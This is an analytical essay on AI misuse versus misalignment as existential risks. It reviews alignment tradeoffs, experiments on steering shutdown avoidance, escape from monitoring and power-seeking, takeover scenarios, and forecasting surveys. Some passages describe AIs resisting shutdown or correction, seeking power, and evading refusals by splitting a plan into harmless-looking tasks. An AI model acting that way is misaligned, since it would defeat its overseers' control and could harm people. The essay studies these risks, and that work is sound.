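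Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match a person's goals at one time, from dynamic alignment, in which they continue to match when the person's goals change. If an attacker had second thoughts, a dynamically aligned AI would stop when told to, but a statically aligned one might carry on and treat the attacker as another obstacle. In that case, a catastrophe that began as misuse would have turned into misalignment.

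Misuse of an obedient superhuman AI can reasonably be called a route without power-seeking as long as the AI would obey an order to stop. The AI would have no independent desire for power, but it would have to be extremely good at gaining it. Thorstad's doubts about whether AI systems are likely to seek power therefore don't rule out this route, because a person could order an AI to seek power. Someone who doubts that any AI could gain so much power has a reason to doubt both this route and the one through power-seeking AI.

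There is some evidence that instructions can produce or suppress behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, escaping monitoring and self-replication. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested six Qwen3 models on 76 scenarios about such behaviour. Each prompt ended with a short instruction that encouraged or discouraged it. In one model, 81.69% of answers proposed or endorsed the behaviour with the encouraging instruction, compared with 2.82% with the discouraging one. The share also fell in the other five models, though one that had not been trained to follow instructions still gave such answers about 25% of the time with the discouraging instruction.

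The experiment did not test the models without either instruction, so it cannot show what they would do by default. It also used small models, and another AI judged their written answers. A superhuman AI with real resources might be harder to steer. Still, the result fits the idea that an AI could seek power because a person wanted it to, and stop when told.

### How alignment could make misuse easier

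People can use an AI to carry out a long and complicated plan only if they can control it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a tradeoff between alignment and misuse based on this point, and they examine several techniques that could contribute to the tradeoff.

| Technique | What it is for | How it could increase the risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Training a model on judgements, by people or another AI, of which answers are better | It makes the model more helpful and honest, including to someone who asks for dangerous information |
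| Representation engineering | Changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity | Someone could use the same precise control to make the model more dishonest or power-seeking |
| Corrigibility | Keeping an AI open to correction from outside | Whoever can correct the AI can also give it a new purpose |

Learning from feedback also trains models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round these refusals, and someone who can train the model further can often remove them cheaply. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced one such training method, acknowledges that the method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

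The risk depends on who can use each technique. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to trick it, but retraining requires more access, and altering its internal activity usually requires the weights. Developers therefore have the greatest power to misuse their own systems, and a government might force them to do so. Anyone who stole the weights, or downloaded a model with public weights, would have much the same power.

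Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think that alignment increases misuse by definition. In principle, developers could align an AI with the interests of everyone who matters morally, so that it wouldn't harm some people on behalf of others. In practice, though, someone could use the same techniques to realign it with narrower interests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see more promise in research on robustness, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, because it could block some attacks without giving anyone finer control over the AI.

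An experiment with language models found a similar tradeoff. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on different sets of written principles. One set described a subordinate agent that accepted human authority, another described a virtuous agent that valued honesty and justice but also its own autonomy, and a third gave general principles for being helpful and harmless. The researchers then tested whether the models would help with harmful activities such as making weapons, and whether they favoured things like gaining power or escaping human monitoring.

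The subordinate models were the least inclined towards power and independence but the easiest to misuse. The virtuous models were especially good at avoiding ordinary harms, but they showed more of the behaviour that would be dangerous in a superhuman AI, and further training increased it. The choice of principles may partly explain this result, since the virtuous models learned to value autonomy, which would naturally lead them to object more to human control. In theory, an AI could strongly object to killing people without objecting to being switched off.

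Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment may be worthwhile even if it always makes misuse easier. As a hypothetical example, if alignment reduced the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 2% and raised the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 3%, the combined risk would fall from 11% to 5%, assuming the two could not both happen. The combined risk could rise if alignment reduced takeover risk by less or increased misuse risk by more.

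*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues, more pessimistically, that teaching AI to do what its operators intend, before teaching it to respect democratically chosen values, might leave the world at greater risk than before. Whether this is right depends on who the operators are and whether anyone can stop them.

### Whether other AIs would protect people

An attacker would probably not be the only one with a superhuman AI. Governments and companies could use their own systems to look for hidden factories, protect computer networks and develop treatments. They would not have to save everyone to prevent extinction, and their AIs could keep protecting the survivors if the attacker later pursued them.

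This defence might work better against misuse than against misalignment. A fault in training could give every copy of a model dangerous goals, including the copies people rely on for protection, whereas a murderous order that one person gives to one AI does not apply to the other copies. Obedient AI therefore makes the threat of misuse more like that of misalignment when the attacker has the only AI than when there are many.

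*If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that defenders might not always win. In its scenario, AIs that follow orders and can improve themselves spread to more and more owners, until one owner tells their AI to hide, become more capable and take over. Whoever attacked first would probably win, because setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than preventing one. The post concludes that the world could survive with a few governments controlling a handful of superhuman AIs, but not indefinitely.

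The chance of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of ordering an attack in any year, the chance of at least one attack with five owners would be about 0.5% in a year and 22% over 50 years. With 1,000 owners, it would be 63% in the first year. These are chances of an attempt, and strong defences could make most attempts fail.

One commenter thought attackers might have such a large advantage in biotechnology, but doubted they would have it everywhere else. Another expected superhuman AIs to warn their owners if an order was likely to end in disaster, and to suggest ways to cooperate. Such advice might prevent a war between governments that wanted to survive, but would not deter someone who wanted the disaster.

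A third commenter saw a contradiction in the argument. If the first attacker could defeat everyone else, a responsible owner who acted earlier could presumably have stopped dangerous rivals from building their own AIs. The post replies that this might be possible but bloody, and that people might put it off until too late. It would also give enormous power to whoever carried it out.

### Whether developers could keep such an AI out of the wrong hands

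The most direct way to reduce the number of people who could order an extermination is to keep the number of owners small. 80,000 Hours suggests reserving the most dangerous abilities for users the developer has vetted. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would then have to steal a model, trick it or find a comparable one with public weights.

None of these is impossible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that hackers have broken into even the NSA and Microsoft, which spend heavily on security. If downloadable models stayed only months behind the best closed ones, as they have on cyber tasks, restricting access to the first models would give defenders only a few months to prepare before others had the same ability.

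Hoscilowicz thinks if models with public weights approached superintelligence and remained easy to steer, the main danger might come from large-scale human misuse instead of uncontrollable AI. Developers could try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it, or make the model stop working properly if anyone retrained it. They could also encrypt the weights so that people could use the model without altering it, but this is currently far too slow for large models. For now, keeping the weights private is the only widely used way to retain control while limiting what attackers can do.

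Restricting access would leave the technology with a few companies and governments, which are much less likely than a terrorist to want extinction but more likely to want lasting power. It could therefore increase the risk of permanent dictatorship even if it reduced the risk of extinction.

### Whether the AI could refuse

An AI with good values might refuse to help kill anyone, whoever gave the order. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI superior to humans in almost every way should usually be able to resist misuse if it has a stable goal of doing so. Such resistance would protect people even from the AI's own developers, which restricting access to the AI cannot do.

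But developers may not want to build such an AI. Customers prefer an assistant that does what they ask, and safety researchers often want people to be able to correct an AI if its goals turn out to be wrong. Training might also only partly succeed, producing an AI that is reliable enough to carry out a complicated plan but doesn't always refuse harmful requests. An attacker would need to find only one way around its refusals, perhaps by dividing the plan into tasks that looked harmless separately.

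How far the AI should go in refusing is a harder question. An AI that refused a murderous order but accepted retraining would be safe only while responsible people controlled its weights, because an attacker with the weights could train it to obey. An AI that fought any attempt to change its values would be much harder to misuse, but its developers would be unable to correct those values if they had chosen the wrong ones.

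## Why many estimates rank misuse below misalignment

Hardly anyone has published a probability that misuse of AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The best-known estimates are for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI that pursues its own goals, and AI usually gets the highest probability of extinction. The difference between these estimates partly reflects a real difference in danger, but it also depends on what counted as a catastrophe, which category AI-enabled attacks were placed in, and who made the estimates.

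### Estimates from 2008 to 2022

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord meant such figures to show the right order of magnitude, not a precise probability. In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks, participants' median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 2% from an engineered pandemic and 5% from superintelligent AI.

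The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. Williams reports its forecasts for pathogens, and Hadshar reports those for AI.

| Who gave the estimate | Pathogens | AI | AI figure ÷ pathogen figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | 2% (engineered only) | 5% | 2.5 |
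| Ord, 2020 | 3.3% (engineered only) | 10% | 3 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 1.01% (natural and engineered) | 3% | 3 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.012% (natural and engineered) | 0.38% | 32 |

The experts' row combines estimates from 29 AI experts and only seven biorisk experts. Fourteen biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, answered the same questions at the start of the tournament, but half had dropped out by the end. Their 1.01% estimate is therefore a very rough guide to what specialists believe.

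These forecasts come from a tournament that closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many participants doubted that very advanced AI would arrive soon. Some of the superforecasters were later told, in a follow-up survey, to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Their median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% in the tournament to 1%, and the AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. Anyone who has since become more confident that such AI is coming has reason to move towards the higher figures. The pathogen forecasts may be just as out of date, since AI has also become much better at biology.

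### Where the gap opens up

The tournament also had questions about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how likely superforecasters thought such a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone.

| Cause | More than 10% die by 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 survive | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 1% |
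| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | about 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 18% |

Superforecasters thought AI was less than three times as likely as engineered pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity, but 38 times as likely to cause extinction. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause the smaller catastrophe. Most of the gap in extinction risk between AI and pathogens therefore comes from the step between killing a tenth of humanity and killing everyone, where a hostile AI, unlike a disease, could keep hunting survivors.

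The ratio of two medians is only approximate, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Forecasters also answered the pathogen questions in a one-off survey without writing down their reasoning, because the organisers feared that discussion might give somebody dangerous ideas. But the pattern is strong, and the AI experts' answers are similar. They gave a 12% chance of the lesser catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction, a ratio of one in four.

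Some forecasters doubted that even AI would kill everyone, arguing that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. That argument is weaker for an obedient AI whose user wants everyone dead, because the user would supply the reason. None of the questions separated that case from one in which an AI acts on its own goals.

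### When researchers compared misuse directly

In August 2020, 75 AI safety and governance researchers answered a survey that did separate the two. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be responsible. One scenario was deliberate misuse, and another was a war between humans that AI had made worse. The other three were kinds of misalignment: a single hostile AI quickly takes over the world, many AIs seek influence and then fail catastrophically, or AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want.

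The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for anything else. Misuse was therefore rated about as likely as each misalignment scenario, but three of the five scenarios involved misalignment and only one was misuse. The median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%, at least four times the median for misuse. Counting war as misuse would narrow the gap to about two to one, although some of those wars would not involve anyone deliberately using AI to do harm.

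The answers are shares of the total existential risk from AI, and the survey did not specify how large that total is. If AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the median share for misuse would imply a 1% to 1.25% chance of catastrophe from misuse. If the total were 1%, the chance from misuse would be about 0.1%.

Researchers also disagreed widely. At least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty). The survey is good evidence that specialists took misuse seriously, but it doesn't strongly support any particular ratio.

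There is little newer evidence of this kind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes a lack of data on which arguments and scenarios experts find most plausible. Recent studies mostly concern smaller disasters over shorter periods.

### Why short-term studies can rank misuse first

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, each rating only the risks they knew about. They gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, compared with about 17% for misalignment. With practical, affordable safeguards, the figures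 fell to 12% and 9%.

Misuse ranks slightly higher here, but the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, so the order could easily be reversed. More important, the study's threshold for a catastrophe was only at least one million deaths (about 0.012% of humanity), $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone.

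The experts' scoring guide, which MIT FutureTech published, puts one million deaths and an existential threat to humanity in the same top level, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% was for extinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result as a 20% risk that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that might kill millions of people. That description omits that a purely financial disaster could also count.

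Saeri and colleagues' 17% estimate for misalignment is far higher than the estimates from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 and AI experts gave 0.35%. The deadlines are roughly the same, but Saeri and colleagues' threshold is about 800 times fewer deaths, which helps to explain the difference. Three more years of rapid progress in AI probably raised their estimates too.

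Forecasts about biological attacks also concern events far below extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make an influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA companies to screen orders and customers.

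*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups, estimating how many people have the skill, how many would try, how many would get past the police and other defences, and how often an attack would become an epidemic. Righetti puts the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI taught many more science graduates to make viruses and helped them plan attacks. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

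Righetti uses a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths for one such epidemic. Even 10 million would be about 0.12% of humanity. A sevenfold increase in the annual risk raises Righetti's expected death toll from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, which matters a great deal to public health but is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. Righetti thinks AI that also helped discover new viruses could raise the expected toll to about 50,000 a year.

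### How well the forecasters did

No one can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the Active Site trial offered a short-term test. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. Most overestimated how well the novices would do, but some groups came much closer than others.

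| Group | Predicted success with the internet | Predicted success with AI and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists know the work best, yet they made the largest errors, perhaps because experts forget how hard their own skills were to learn. The groups were small, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

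After learning the result, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change was reasonable, because a trial of 2025 models is weak evidence about what people could do with 2028 models. If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast would be 0.7%.

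Forecasters made the opposite mistake about computer-based tests, underestimating how quickly AI would improve. Most people in the institute's earlier survey did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. That met the condition for the 1.5% forecast. Yet Parry and colleagues' survey later that year still had a median forecast of 0.3%, even though its definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different respondents, but those in the later one evidently did not think the test result had made an epidemic five times as likely.

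Superforecasters' better record in this trial is only a small reason to trust their lower estimates of extinction, because predicting a laboratory result a few months ahead is very different from predicting human extinction decades ahead. Hadshar also says there is limited evidence on how well superforecasters do with technical subjects or unprecedented events.

### From 100,000 deaths to eight billion

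Some researchers try to bridge the gap between ordinary attacks and extinction with a power law. In many records of wars and terrorist attacks, larger events become rarer at a steady rate. If the number of deaths follows a power law with exponent *a*, then:

P(at least 8 billion deaths, given at least 100,000) = (8 billion ÷ 100,000)^−a = 80,000^−a

The last column of the table assumes a constant 0.3% annual chance of an attack with at least 100,000 deaths.

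| Exponent *a* | Chance that a 100,000-death attack kills 8 billion | Chance of this over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | about 1 in 100 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 280 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 1 in 80,000 | 0.0003% |
| 1.5 | about 1 in 23 million | 0.000001% |

Raising the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% would multiply the last column by about five, but raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1 would divide it by about 280. An estimate of extinction risk therefore depends much more on the exponent than on how often attacks happen. AI could change the exponent only by making attacks deadlier, which is more likely if it helps experts than if it helps novices.

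Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used this method with the two lower exponents. For terrorism, they assumed an exponent of 0.5 and one biological attack a year, which gave an annual chance of about 1 in 70,000 that an attack would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that one in ten such attacks would lead to extinction, for example because society broke down, so the annual extinction risk was 1.4 in a million.

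For war, they used an exponent of 0.41, a new war every two years, and a one in ten chance that biological weapons would cause the deaths in the most extreme wars. With the same final step, this gave an annual risk of 0.5 in a million. The two figures together come to about 0.02% a century, roughly 1/175 of Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Thorstad points out that even the published power-law estimate most favourable to Ord's case is orders of magnitude lower than that.

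Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second method started from estimates of how likely risky virus research is to cause a pandemic. They assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be existential, which gave an annual extinction risk between 0.016 and 0.8 in a million. They call the one-in-10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" and stress that all their estimates are rough guesses.

Some of their other assumptions look too high. In the formula, every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents behind their attack rate, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed anyone. Using one deadly attack in 42 years instead of one a year would make the terrorism estimate 42 times lower. The one-in-ten chance of extinction after 5 billion deaths also seems far too high, since Rodriguez judged extinction "very unlikely" even if 90% of people died.

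A more basic problem is that power laws don't account for the last survivors being the hardest people to reach. Eight billion deaths would leave 200 million survivors today. With an exponent of 0.5, the formula implies that about 99% of attacks that killed at least 8 billion people would also kill the other 200 million.

Data on the largest terrorist attacks are also scarce. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) notes that the 9/11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest attack, and that large fluctuations among the biggest attacks make their probability hard to estimate. An attack that killed everyone would be nearly three million times as deadly as 9/11, and records of past attacks cannot show that the same relationship between size and frequency holds at that scale.

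The deadliest events tend to be rarer than a power law fitted to the whole record would predict. Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, therefore fitted many kinds of curve to conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, and fitted power laws to only the deadliest years. Grilo's earlier studies of wars and terrorist attacks, which also compared many curves, had found astronomically low annual probabilities of extinction.

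Estimates this low are overconfident. A reply to Grilo, *Vasco, how do your estimates account for model uncertainty?*, argues that only about 4 billion species have ever existed, so even near-certainty that conflict had never wiped one out would not justify a starting probability much below one in 4 billion. A small doubt about the choice of curve also matters. A 1% chance that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism estimate was right would contribute 1.4 in 100 million to the annual risk, however low the risk was in the other 99% of cases.

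The historical record also comes from a time when almost nobody could make a pandemic weapon. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their models leave out new technology, which they consider the main source of future risk. Power laws give a reason to doubt the 1 in 30 estimate, but they can't be used to predict how deadly an attack with the AI of 2040 might be.

### Who answered, and how they heard the question

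People with different backgrounds gave very different estimates. A reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the finding that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has done much to promote concern about extinction. The organisers also recruited some experts through groups that work on existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than most people in their fields.

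Dropouts may have made this worse. Another commenter noted that 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. However, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Selection may therefore have raised the experts' estimates for every danger, which would change the size of the estimates more than their ranking.

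The wording of a question can matter even more. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. Even so, there is little reason to trust small percentages from surveys as exact figures.

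Many AI researchers worry more about misuse than misalignment when they answer in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* When asked for their one greatest worry, 10.6% named malicious use, 4% named alignment and control, and 3% named existential risk. Another 9.9% named "misuse", but this category mostly meant using AI incorrectly or inappropriately.

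This is consistent with the estimates that put misalignment first, because people may worry most about harms that are likely and could happen soon. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a separate survey of 2,778 AI authors in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Someone could give that answer and still worry more about criminals using AI next year.

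### How much reclassifying would change

If a terrorist used AI to design a disease that killed everyone, this would fall under engineered pandemics in Ord's list but under misuse in the 2020 survey. In the tournament it could count under both engineered pathogens and AI, and participants mentioned biological weapons as one way AI might cause extinction. Saeri and colleagues had separate categories for weapons and dangerous AI capabilities, and they accept that an AI helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

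It is not always clear which catastrophes a forecast attributes to AI. One contributor to forecasts by the group Samotsvety (2024) noted an overlap with the AI category and was unsure whether it included wars caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". People might disagree about whether that covers a pandemic that a human released with AI's help.

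Overlap may also explain a disagreement in the tournament over extinction from pathogens. Biorisk experts' estimate was more than 80 times as high as superforecasters', although the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and biological attacks. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. If so, their pathogen estimate includes some risk from misalignment.

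Double counting makes little difference to the superforecasters' total, because they gave engineered pathogens only 0.01%, compared with 0.38% for AI. It matters more how much of the 0.38% they would have assigned to AI systems following human orders. That share would have to be about half for misuse to equal misalignment, even if every engineered pandemic were counted as misuse. Nobody asked them for that share, but most of the arguments they recorded were about what an AI would do for its own reasons.

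Ord's ranking could change more easily. Besides engineered pandemics, Ord gives 1 in 50 to other risks from human activity and 1 in 30 to unforeseen ones. If AI misuse accounted for all three, its simple total would be about 8.7%, close to the 10% for unaligned AI. That is an extreme assumption, since some of those catastrophes would be accidents and others would not involve AI. Ord's figures do put misuse below misalignment, but the gap is small enough to depend on judgements Ord never tried to make precisely.

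Questions about extinction also leave out permanent dictatorship. A ruler with an obedient AI might keep billions of people alive, so the tournament's extinction figures exclude what may be the most plausible way for misuse to cause an existential catastrophe. They also exclude a misaligned AI that takes control without killing everyone, so it is unclear which risk they understate more.

Interest in the risk of humans using AI to take over has grown. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders and thinkers on existential risk answered a survey about priorities. Forty-three wanted more resources for preventing this kind of takeover, while opinion leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI. These were views about where extra effort would help most, not about which danger was greater. A participant also noted that several prominent memos for the meeting had argued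 for prioritising human takeover.
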